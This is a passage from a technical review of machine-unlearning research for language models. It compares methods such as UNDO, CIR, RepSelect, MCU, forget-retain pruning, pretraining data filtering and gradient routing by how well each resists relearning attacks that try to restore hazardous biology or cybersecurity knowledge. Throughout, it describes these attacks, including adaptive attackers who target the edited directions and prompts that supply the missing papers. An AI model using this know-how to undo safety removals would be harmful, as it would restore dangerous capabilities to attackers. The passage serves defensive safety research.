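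Damage without a rebuild can help the attacker. In some of their WMDP attacks, Lee and colleagues slightly damaged the unlearned model before relearning, using UNDO's formula with α = 0.05. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others. The damage may have disrupted the mechanism that hid the knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

### Bruce Lee's stronger claim

In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's first author, Bruce Lee, goes further than the paper. Lee offers a personal view of robust unlearning after training: "Existing methods don't work, and I suspect that no method will."

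Lee argues that a network learns whatever weights help it predict text, and that the same weights end up supporting many abilities. What people regard as one ability arises from that whole structure, so removing it means reorganising the structure, which takes more work the more has to change. An edit that changes little leaves the structure in place, and further training will reconnect it more readily than build a new one. Lee admits to having no formal argument for this last step, only results consistent with it.

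On this view, a developer has to damage the network enough to destroy the relevant structure. Lee calls such damage necessary but not sufficient, since a given amount may leave the ability in place. The amount needed probably depends on the size of the model, how long it trained and what the ability is. The developer still has to repair the network and then attack it to see whether the ability returns. Lee concludes that robust unlearning that takes little compute is probably impossible, at least until the largest models are sparse and fully interpretable. Lee would prefer to train models from the start so that removable knowledge sits in its own weights.

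If damage means destroying the structure that supports an ability, then lasting removal requires damage almost by definition. The disputed claim is that the damage must be so broad that repairing it takes about as much work as retraining.

Lee's premise gives a reason to doubt that lasting removal must do so much damage. Korean made up half of what the reference model read, and multiplication and division were two of the four operations that the arithmetic model learned, whereas weapons-relevant biology is a tiny share of what a language model learns. If the damage required depends on how much structure has to change, removing something so narrow could require little, provided the developer can find where it is. UNDO damages every weight by the same rule, without first locating the knowledge to be removed. The damage it does is therefore an upper limit on what lasting removal requires in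 these networks, and a more precise method might do much less.

The failures of earlier methods don't show that lasting forgetting requires damage. Matching an oracle failed because it corrected only outputs, and SAM prepares a model for small changes in its weights when an attack can make large ones. These failures give us reason to expect similar methods to fail, but little reason to expect the same of an edit that finds and changes the structure itself. Sondej and colleagues report that after their narrower edit, an attack brought the probability of correct answers back to only 3.8%, compared with 14.8% after NPO.

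Another apparent counterexample shows why the strength of the attack matters. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines NPO with a protective method called BECON on Zephyr-7B. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, the model with plain NPO got 63% of the WMDP biology questions right, while the protected model got 36%, which is still above chance. But Lee and colleagues' attack used 4,000 passages on language networks a seventieth the size of Zephyr. Bruce Lee's claim concerns a determined attacker, so a removal that withstands relearning on 60 samples doesn't refute it.

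### How deep must the change go?

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for the point at which forgetting becomes irreversible. They call forgetting catastrophic if it also ruins abilities the model was meant to keep, and reversible if brief relearning restores nearly all of the lost performance on the forget set. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

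They also measured how far an edit shifted a model's internal activations. In each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most, then measured how far the edited model's activations had moved in that plane. They averaged this distance over all layers and called the result the mean PCA distance, after principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding such directions.

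One experiment used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 consecutive removal requests. The model was then fine-tuned on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, differs between the rows.

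| Learning rate during unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning, then relearning (%) | Retain accuracy after unlearning, then relearning (%) | PCA distance on forget set after unlearning, then relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8, then 80.8 | 14.4, then 65.2 | 9.6, then 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 | 11.5, then 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 | 133.2, then 104.6 |

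At the two lower rates, the model appeared badly damaged, but relearning restored almost everything. The retained ability came back even though the fine-tuning used only the forget set, so most of it had probably remained in the weights. At the highest rate, neither kind of knowledge returned. Accuracy before relearning was very low at all three rates, so it was a poor guide to whether the loss was reversible. The PCA distance was a better guide, since it was more than ten times as large at the highest rate.

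Xu and colleagues argue that small changes mostly suppress answers near the output and are easy to reverse, whereas large changes across many layers compound one another, and a short round of training cannot undo them.

This agrees with Bruce Lee's view that shallow changes don't last. It is poor evidence that lasting removal requires broad damage, because the only irreversible model in the table had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues also limited relearning to the amount of text in the forget set, and a longer attack might have recovered more.

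One less extreme edit used NPO at the highest learning rate, with a term that kept predictions on the retain data close to the original model's. After relearning, forget accuracy was 60.7%, 18 points below where it began, and retain accuracy was still down by 11 points. With no repair afterwards, more lasting forgetting came with lasting harm to knowledge the model should have kept.

Xu and colleagues came closer to the goal in one case, when they combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that restricts the edit to the most influential weights. Fifty unlearning requests lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. Retain accuracy ended at 58.3%, seven points below the original.

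They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the "seemingly" is justified. The relearning used no text from the forget set, while in their main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. This edit moved the model's activations on the forget set by 11.8. The edit at the middle learning rate in the table moved them almost exactly as far, and relearning on the forget set reversed it completely. Much of the apparent permanence may therefore come from the weaker attack. Xu and colleagues claim only that their measure predicts recovery when the attacker's texts and amount of training stay fixed.

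### What distillation can repair

A network that UNDO has just damaged may be useless, but nobody has to use it in that state, so the harm that matters is whatever the finished model still lacks. Some of that harm may come from stopping the repair too early, and some from knowledge the teacher lost during unlearning, because the student copies the teacher's gaps too.

The arithmetic experiment had both kinds of loss. The original model solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems, and maximum-entropy unlearning lowered this to 79.5% in the teacher. A student that stopped at 95% of the teacher's performance would solve 75.5%. More distillation could recover four of the 12 percentage points lost. The other eight were lost before the noise was added, and training on that teacher's outputs would be unlikely to restore them, however long it continued.

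The teacher's predictions therefore have to be selective if an attacker is to gain nothing from the finished model. In biology, they would have to be nearly useless on weapons-relevant virology but good on textbook virology. The CUT model that failed introductory virology would make a bad teacher, because its student would fail too.

But the teacher doesn't have to meet as high a standard as an ordinary unlearned model. It only has to keep hazardous knowledge out of its outputs, because a fresh student never receives its weights. The teacher can keep every representation that hazardous and harmless virology share, and the student will build its own from outputs that express only the harmless part. This avoids removing knowledge from a shared representation, the step that must cause harm according to the strong claim. If the repair is complete, robustness mostly requires more computing, and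 any remaining loss of selectivity comes from the teacher.

The teacher must hide the knowledge in every form the distillation text might draw out. Lee and colleagues met this problem while preparing their WMDP experiments. They suspected that the benchmark's forget and retain texts differed in superficial ways, so that a model could satisfy the unlearning objective by responding to those differences and still answer the test questions. They had another language model rewrite both collections as questions and answers, which made subject matter the main difference between them.

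The repair also has to cover everything worth keeping, because UNDO damages the model's knowledge of all subjects and distillation restores only what its training texts draw on. About 70% of the text used to repair Gemma-2-2B came from educational web pages and Wikipedia, and most of the rest was synthetic instructions and replies. A specialised subject such as virology would probably be among the last to recover.

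A developer could use less compute by choosing a smaller α, but the student would then keep more of the teacher's weights. Bruce Lee argues for a fresh student by citing research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated text, but only if the two began from the same weights. This research also suggests a risk for UNDO at α = 0.25, where the student starts with three-quarters of every weight in the teacher and might recover some of the knowledge suppressed in it.

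Unlearning before distillation adds little to the cost for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller product. But a company that wants to release the large model itself would have to pay for something close to a second pretraining, and might have to pay again whenever it found more knowledge to remove.

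## Can a more selective edit also last longer?

Bruce Lee suspects that knowledge can't be removed for good without broad damage to the network. Sondej and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view: "Selectivity, not update strength, is what makes unlearning stick." They argue that most edits disrupt patterns that the target facts share with other material. This harms the retained knowledge and makes the edit easy to undo, because an attacker can repair the shared patterns by training on texts that use them, even if those texts contain none of the removed facts. An edit to patterns that only the target facts use would avoid both problems, as the edit along the specific direction did in the two-direction example.

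Sondej and Yang illustrated the problem with a small Llama model and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They calculated the weight change that would make "Paris" less likely and compared it with the equivalent changes for other facts. Its cosine similarity with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for simple chemistry facts. Most of the change would therefore affect what the two sentences about capitals have in common, such as the idea of a capital city, and an attacker who trained the model on other capitals would restore that shared knowledge.

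A narrower edit is still possible at a similarity of 0.84, because the part of the change perpendicular to the Madrid one has 54% of the original length. But a narrow edit based on English text may leave the fact available in other languages, since the similarity between the English sentence and its translation was about 0.5 in German and Spanish, 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese.

### Filtering weights, then representations

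MUDMAN (2025), an earlier method by Sondej, Yang and two colleagues, changes an individual weight only if the forgetting and retaining updates would move it in the same direction, a rule much like SAGO's. It also trains against simulated relearning and keeps the size of each update fixed.

Sondej and Yang later tested this kind of filter on the Paris fact. They used a third fact, about Rome, to decide which weights to leave alone, then measured the harm to the fact about Madrid. When they filtered weights one at a time, the harm was 33% as large as the desired effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Filtering whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced it to 5%.

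Rows and columns matter because training changes a weight matrix by multiplying two lists of numbers. For each word, these are the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output, which measure how changes there would affect the loss. A common pattern in the activations therefore affects many weights at once, and removing it before multiplying removes its contribution to all of them.

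Their 2025 method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), does this in each MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. It finds the average activation on the forget set and the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. It removes the average and the top 24 components from the activations, does the same for the gradients with 36 components, and computes the update from what remains. The assumption is that a pattern common to many forget texts is unlikely to be specific to any one fact.

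Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They let two older methods raise it by 3%, because neither had achieved much at the stricter limit. After an attack that trained the model on different facts from the same subject, CIR's drop in accuracy was 80 times that of the better older method in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These multiples are less dramatic than they sound. The model originally scored about 64% on the biology questions and guessing gives 25%, so the older method's lasting drop there was at most about half a percentage point.

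They also proposed a rule based on 50 runs of CIR variants on cybersecurity. Forgetting achieved before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible.

### How RepSelect chooses its edit

RepSelect, published in June 2026, develops the same idea into a single update. It works as follows:

1. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the forget set for one pass, so that the model readily shows the target knowledge or behaviour.
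2. With the adapter active, run the forget set through the model and add up the weight gradients that would make its text less likely, without yet changing the model's weights.
3. Discard the adapter. For each MLP matrix, use singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into directions ranked by strength, to find the 512 strongest directions in the summed gradient.
4. Damp those directions on both the activation side and the output-gradient side.
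5. Apply what is left in one step, at a strength that keeps the model within the disruption budget.

On the activation side, the damping is

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ)⟨a, vᵢ⟩vᵢ,

where a is a list of activations, vᵢ is the i-th strongest direction, λᵢ is its strength, and λₘᵢₙ is the strength of the weakest of the 512. The term ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ is the amount of a that lies along vᵢ. The formula multiplies that amount by λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ, so a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 5% of it. Everything outside the 512 directions stays the same.

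Damping both sides reverses the order of the strongest directions. If a direction starts out ten times as strong as the weakest, damping one side cuts it to a tenth of its strength and damping the other cuts it to a tenth again, which leaves it a tenth as strong as the weakest. Without damping, the method could not remove much knowledge within the budget.

The temporary adapter made little difference on WMDP, where the original model already shows its knowledge. On the other three datasets, leaving it out reduced the gain by 14–66%. When a model rarely shows a harmful tendency, the gradients contain little signal about it, so the method has to bring the tendency out first.

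RepSelect makes only one pass over the forget set because Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs produced more forgetting when measured before an attack but less when measured after it. They conclude that later updates are less robust than earlier ones. One possible reason is that the first pass achieves most of the forgetting possible through the specific directions, and later passes lower the answers' probability in ways that are easier to undo. A developer who chose the length of a run by its score before any attack would therefore choose too long a run.

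### Do edits fail because attacks restore the same directions?

Sondej and colleagues use two measurements from Llama-3.1-8B to explain why earlier edits fail. First, the 50 directions in which forget-set activations vary most account for 36.4% of the variance of retain-set activations, so an edit along them is likely to harm retained knowledge. Second, of the weight change within the strongest directions they analysed, those 50 contained 34% for a simulated 50-step fine-tuning attack, 33–41% for the older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

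The 36.4% figure doesn't match the paper's breakdown, which gives only 14.4% for the top 100 directions together. It would match if it were a share of the variance within the top 400 directions, but the corresponding figure for Qwen3.5-9B, 30.5%, doesn't fit that reading. The breakdown still supports the weaker claim that, on average, each of the top 100 directions carries about four times as much retain variance as each of those ranked 301 to 400.

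It also weakens Sondej and colleagues' description of the remaining directions as specific to the forget set. The top ten directions hold 19.3% of the forget set's variance and 4.5% of the retain set's, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 301 to 400, the ratio is only 1.4. The directions beyond the top 400, where most of RepSelect's edit lies, together hold about 72% of the retain variance but only about 35% of the forget variance. RepSelect may still do little harm because it spreads its edit over thousands of directions that each carry very little activity.

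The sentences that activate each direction most somewhat support the description. In one model, a strong direction responded to broad themes such as anthrax and terrorism, while a weak one responded to statements about a particular laboratory strain of rotavirus. But these are only a few examples, and another weak direction responded to a piece of general knowledge, that the whooping cough pathogen is a bacterium.

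RepSelect's low share in the top 50 also follows from its design, which damps strong directions. An experiment that confined the edit to one band of directions at a time gives better evidence that location matters. Edits in the weaker bands generally caused more forgetting before the attack, and the attack reversed less of it. For animal cruelty in Qwen3.5-9B, edits in the stronger bands caused more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it.

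Sondej and colleagues also prove a result about how far an attack can overlap with an edit. Let G be the summed gradient on the forget set, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … along its directions. If the edit avoids the top k directions entirely and the attacker's update is a multiple of G, the share of the attack that falls among the edited directions is

εₖ = Σ_{i>k} σᵢ² / Σᵢ σᵢ².

With strengths of 10, 5, 1 and 1 and k = 2, this is 2/127, or 1.6%. The share shrinks as k grows.

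The result is less reassuring than it looks because it limits only the share of the attack that overlaps with the edit, not the attack's size. The 1.6% limit is a share of squared length, which is about an eighth of the attack's length, so an attack eight times as large as the edit could have an overlapping part as large as the whole edit. The proof also applies only to edits that avoid strong directions completely, whereas RepSelect just damps them, and it doesn't cover attacks that rebuild an answer in weights the edit never changed.

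### The comparison at equal disruption

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Three datasets covered knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and facts about ten famous people), and two covered tendencies (sycophancy and giving advice on harming animals). They limited every method to a KL divergence of 0.01 on Wikipedia text and gave each the same number of trials to find good settings.

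The main score is the average probability that a model gives each word, or piece of a word, in a correct or harmful answer. Sondej and colleagues measured how far this score dropped below that of an unedited model after the same attack on both. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times the best older method's, with a median of 10. They averaged the best ten of each method's 30 trials, which could favour erratic methods, but RepSelect's advantage was also clear at the median trial.

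The table gives the scores for WMDP biology in Llama-3.1-8B. NPO did best among the older methods here.

| Attack | Original model (%) | NPO (%) | RepSelect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding weights to four bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

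In biology, most of RepSelect's advantage over NPO existed before the attack. RepSelect had lowered the score by 14.0 points and NPO by 2.3. After the attack, which trained the models on related facts, the drops were 13.0 and 2.0 points, so NPO also kept most of its small effect. The experiment therefore shows that RepSelect can remove much more knowledge for the same general harm and that the removal withstands this attack, but not that NPO's removal was easy to reverse. The tendency datasets give better evidence of a difference in robustness, because some older methods matched RepSelect before the attack and lost almost all of their effect after it.

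An attacker who knows how RepSelect works might aim for the directions it edits. Sondej and colleagues tested two such attackers. The first estimated the strong directions from its own texts and damped them in its updates, as RepSelect does. This raised the score from 1.7% to 2.3%, less than the 3.3% that ordinary fine-tuning reached on the same model. The second removed the top 512 directions from its updates and reached 2.7% at best, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Weak directions probably differ from fact to fact, so training on some facts gives an attacker little information about how to repair others.

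RepSelect's results on the same task depended heavily on the KL limit, which had been set to 0.01. Its score after the attack was 7.7% with a limit of 0.003 and 0.5% with a limit of 0.3, while the older methods stayed above 11% at every limit. RepSelect's MMLU score was between 68.7% and 70.4% for limits up to 0.03, close to the original 71.3%, but it fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3.

RepSelect thus improves the tradeoff but does not remove it, since the most lasting removal still lowered general ability by more than 20 points. The sweep is also evidence against the earlier rule that forgetting is reversible once it causes a slight disruption, because the forgetting that survived the attack kept increasing at limits where the model was considerably damaged. However, the two experiments measured disruption differently.

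### What the attacks and measures leave out

The biology test has only 95 questions, so some unusual ones could shift the average, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 16.8% to 3.8%, especially when other models and datasets show the same pattern. The small size of the attack is a more serious limit. The attacker has 282 short sentences about other questions, around 5,000 words in total. Lee and colleagues' attack used about eight million tokens on much smaller networks, and the attacks on models trained with filtered data are also far larger.

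Sondej and colleagues tuned the learning rate so that the attack stopped making progress within its ten passes. More passes over the same sentences would therefore probably recover little. A larger and more varied set of sentences might recover more, because it would be more likely to use the weaker directions that RepSelect edits.

The disruption budget is an average over general text, so it can hide damage to a narrow subject. Sondej and colleagues ran one check closer to the target, in which the edited Llama model continued 57 passages of biology text from the web. Its continuations contained 30.8% of the words in the real ones, compared with 31.3% for the original model. This makes a general loss of biology knowledge unlikely, but the check could easily miss damage to virology. Word overlap is also a coarse measure, since even the original model scored low.

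RepSelect also needs a separate test of whether the edited model can still recognise correct answers. Sondej and Yang found that lowering the score of each answer word was very good at stopping a model from recalling answers but did not stop it from recognising them in multiple-choice questions. RepSelect's objective also acts on the predicted words, and its main score measures recall. After the attack, the edited Llama model's own replies contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for NPO. This is still a measure of recall, whereas Shone and Dunlap's comparison of answer probabilities would test recognition.

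On the animal-cruelty dataset, the score after the attack was only 13% lower than the unedited model's. Sondej and colleagues argue that the score is an average per token, so reductions multiply over a reply. If each of 50 tokens is 13% less likely, the whole reply keeps 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. The arithmetic is right for one exact wording, but the model could still give the same advice in other words, so the calculation provides little evidence of how often it would give harmful advice. Measuring that would require sampling replies and counting the harmful ones.

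Sondej and Yang had expected tendencies to be harder to remove than facts. CIR treats common patterns as irrelevant, which makes sense for individual facts. But a harmful tendency may appear as a common pattern across many texts, and damping that pattern could protect the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

Sondej and Yang also note that WMDP covers a small sample of hazardous biology. They think real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, using forget sets that experts would have to write and keep secret. Removing each extra fact would disrupt the model further, so success on 189 questions doesn't show how much a full removal would damage the model.

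### An outside test of CIR

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, by other researchers, includes new runs of CIR on the question sets that CIR's inventors chose. The attacker trained on 80% of the facts for 100 passes, and the test used the other 20%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. MLP breaking, the forgetting objective that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, trains the MLPs to stop producing their original outputs on forget text.

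| Method | Cybersecurity after removal, then attack (%) | Biology after removal, then attack (%) | MMLU after biology removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1, then 57.0 | 29.0, then 69.0 | 56.1 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2, then 28.5 | 25.9, then 31.4 | 64.9 |
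| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 64.5 |

Adding CIR to the same objective preserved more general ability and reduced how much the attack recovered. In biology, the edited model lost only 0.3 points on MMLU, and the attack recovered about eight points instead of 29. This is good outside evidence that selectivity and robustness can increase together. CIR also worked reasonably well on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, though on Qwen the attack raised cybersecurity accuracy from 28.0% to 41.7%.

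These runs test RepSelect's predecessor, which uses a different objective and removes far fewer directions. They support the principle both methods share, filtering common patterns out of an update, but they can't confirm RepSelect's results.

### Why weak directions might recover slowly

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* introduces minor component unlearning (MCU), the method in the last row. While CIR filters the gradients, MCU changes the forgetting objective. It removes the average activation and the strongest principal components from the activations before calculating the loss, so the objective rewards changes in the minor components, the directions in which activations vary least.

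The researchers first tracked how activations moved during gradient ascent and then during relearning. The edit mostly changed the strongest components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor components were smaller but lasted better. To explain this, the paper treats the network as linear near its original weights and derives an approximate formula for the share of an edit that an attack reverses along component k:

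recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of attack steps, and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of a change along one component. If a second component has a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 2.3% of a change along it, and reversing 90% would take 100 times as many steps.

On this formula alone, minor components only delay recovery, and an attacker who trains for long enough would succeed. The paper adds that facts use these components in different ways, so the gradients from an attacker's texts tend to cancel out along them, however long training lasts. That would make the protection more permanent, but the argument assumes that minor components are specific to individual texts. It also applies only to facts that the attacker doesn't have, and an attacker with a large enough collection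 of texts may have many of the removed facts.

Removing the strongest components from the loss seems to make the edit more robust than removing other directions does. With the same objective and CIR in place, removing the strongest 32 components gave 31.6% accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack, while removing the next 32 gave 36.9% and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%.

MCU did much less without CIR. Adding it to MLP breaking alone lowered biology accuracy after the attack only from 58.8% to 57.5%. The paper describes CIR with MCU as better than all the other combinations, but CIR with SAM did better in cybersecurity, at 28.5% compared with 31.6%. But SAM made the biology result slightly worse, and in Sondej and colleagues' experiments it did not help NPO at all. Protection against small weight changes may be more useful once an edit is selective.

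CIR's changes to the activations still fell mostly along the strongest components, yet its removal lasted much better than removal without the filter. The position of a change in activation space therefore can't account for all of its robustness. The paper offers another explanation for CIR, which is that its filter puts the weight changes where the attacker's loss is nearly flat. Training moves the weights slowly there, so undoing the edit takes longer. Sondej and Yang had explained CIR in terms of shared common representations, but the paper argues that the method does not necessarily follow from that idea.

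### A different account of which weights matter

*Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) also attributes robustness to selectivity, but it defines selectivity by individual weights. Its score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), asks whether an edit changed the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. The importance of a weight W to the forget set is roughly |W| · x_f / x_r, where x_f and x_r measure how active the weight's input is on forget and retain text. Its importance to the retain set uses the inverse ratio. FRAG is then

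cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where F and R are the two sets of importance values, D contains the squared change to each weight, and cos is cosine similarity. Calculating it requires no relearning attack and takes 25 seconds on a model with one billion weights, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack in the paper.

A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on text that leaves the input inactive does not change the weight. An edit to weights whose inputs are active only on forget text should therefore survive training on retained material. The protection weakens if the attacker also trains on forget text, which activates those inputs.

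Across 30 edited models on TOFU, excluding those the edit had ruined, models with higher FRAG scores tended to recover less of the removed knowledge after training on both the forget and retain sets. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean that recovery always fell as the score rose. The correlation between recovery and the total distance the weights had moved was only −0.36. Distance is a weaker predictor partly because random noise can move a model's weights a long way without removing anything. When the researchers added noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until its weights had moved about as far as those of a pruned version, its score on WMDP cybersecurity fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

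FRAG mainly distinguishes pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change nearly all weights a little. These other methods all have FRAG scores close to zero, and according to the paper, FRAG ranks them only coarsely. The correlation may therefore depend largely on the difference between pruning and the other methods.

The paper's own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), typically sets 3% of the MLP weights to zero. It chooses weights that are large and important to the forget set, with a penalty for importance to the retain set. On the smaller TOFU model, one version of FRP preserved about as much general usefulness (0.494) as NPO (0.487). After the strongest attack, the model completed the forgotten answers less readily with FRP (0.201) than with NPO (0.331). An oracle scored 0.071 after the same attack and had a usefulness of 0.596, so FRP improved on NPO but remained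 well short of complete removal without loss of usefulness.

FRP did less well in the test on hazardous knowledge. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained text did not restore it. But 42.9% is still far above chance, and the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, but it removed less knowledge and lost most of its effect in the attack. As is common, the more robust method reduced general ability more.

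RepSelect, MCU and FRAG agree that the location of an edit matters more than its size, and that edits to widely used parts of a network are harmful and easy to repair. They disagree about where a lasting edit should go. FRAG favours weights whose inputs are much more active on forget text than on retain text. RepSelect damps the directions with the highest ratio of forget to retain variance, although by FRAG's reasoning these should be among the better places for an edit.

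The accounts disagree partly because they assume different attackers. An attacker who trains on retained text can't easily restore a pattern that only biology activates, so edits to the strong biology directions are fairly safe. An attacker who trains on other hazardous biology texts activates those directions constantly and will restore them first. To resist both attackers, an edit would have to target patterns that neither ordinary text nor related hazardous text uses much, and such patterns are likely to be specific to individual facts.

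Scoring a RepSelect model with FRAG would test the two accounts against each other. RepSelect changes many weights slightly, so its score would probably be low. If the model still resisted an attack with a large collection of related texts, an edit could last without concentrating on the weights that FRAG favours.

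## Does separating knowledge during training avoid the tradeoff?

RepSelect and the other selective edits have to find the target knowledge in a finished network. A developer who acts before or during training can avoid this search in two ways. Data filtering removes texts about the target from the training data. Confinement keeps those texts but stores most of what the model learns from them in a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later delete.

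### Training without the hazardous texts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents related to biological weapons. They screened the training data in three steps:

1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set.
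2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged whether each remaining document contained the knowledge to keep out. The program removed those that probably did.

The stronger of the two filters used no classifier and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The weaker filter treated the main training data the same way and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. In that last stage, the term list flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier kept nearly half of those, so the list alone seems to remove a lot of harmless text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

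The filtered models lost no ability outside biology on MMLU or on three tests of common sense and language prediction. On WMDP biology, they did no better than chance when scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers without listing them as options. On lettered multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does.

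O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, a far larger attack than the one on RepSelect. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

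O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a very large attack, since anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding suitable text than running the extra steps. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for the hazardous material an attacker would need.

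The experiment is weaker evidence about neighbouring knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's biology subjects, including virology, separately from the rest. They describe filtering's effects on general performance as minor, but their claim of no loss covers only unrelated abilities. They also stopped at a scale where the unfiltered model got just 50% of WMDP biology questions right. Filtering could cause a larger loss in a model that would otherwise learn more advanced biology.

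Filtering seems less useful against harmful tendencies than against scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that other researchers' models, trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed, were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that scientific knowledge is easier to keep out because it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents.

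### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, but a non-expert should need the abstract.

The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They had kept the general ability to find answers in scientific passages, which works on hazardous passages too. A model connected to a search engine could fetch such passages itself, so filtering offers little protection for information that is easy to find online.

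Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. The test was easy for the models because every abstract contained the answer to its question, so it doesn't show that a filtered model could combine many documents into a working plan.

### Gradient routing

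Filtering also produces only one model per training run, with one fixed gap in its knowledge, and any hazardous document that the screening misses trains the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues designed gradient routing (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) particularly to deal with the missed documents.

Ordinary training passes the prediction error backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone and blocks or weakens parts of this backward signal, depending on the text. If D(v) is the signal that reaches part v of the network, then

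D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over the parts u that take v's output as their input, and ∂u/∂v measures how strongly v affects u. The developer chooses the factors α for each piece of text. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops that text from changing weights through that connection. A developer can therefore make virology texts train one small region of the network and later delete the region.

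The method also affects text it isn't applied to. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for a broader subject, it helps to predict related text that nobody routed, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

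Their test on hazardous knowledge was small. They trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words and word parts, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on WMDP biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion at first harmed general ability more than the target knowledge. Brief retraining on web text reversed most of the general damage. After an attack that trained the model on two hazardous texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on WMDP texts and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was selective by then, but training on two texts is a very weak attack.

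### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a stricter version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed in the Anthropic Fellows programme. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between words) for the target, and applies different rules to three kinds of text:

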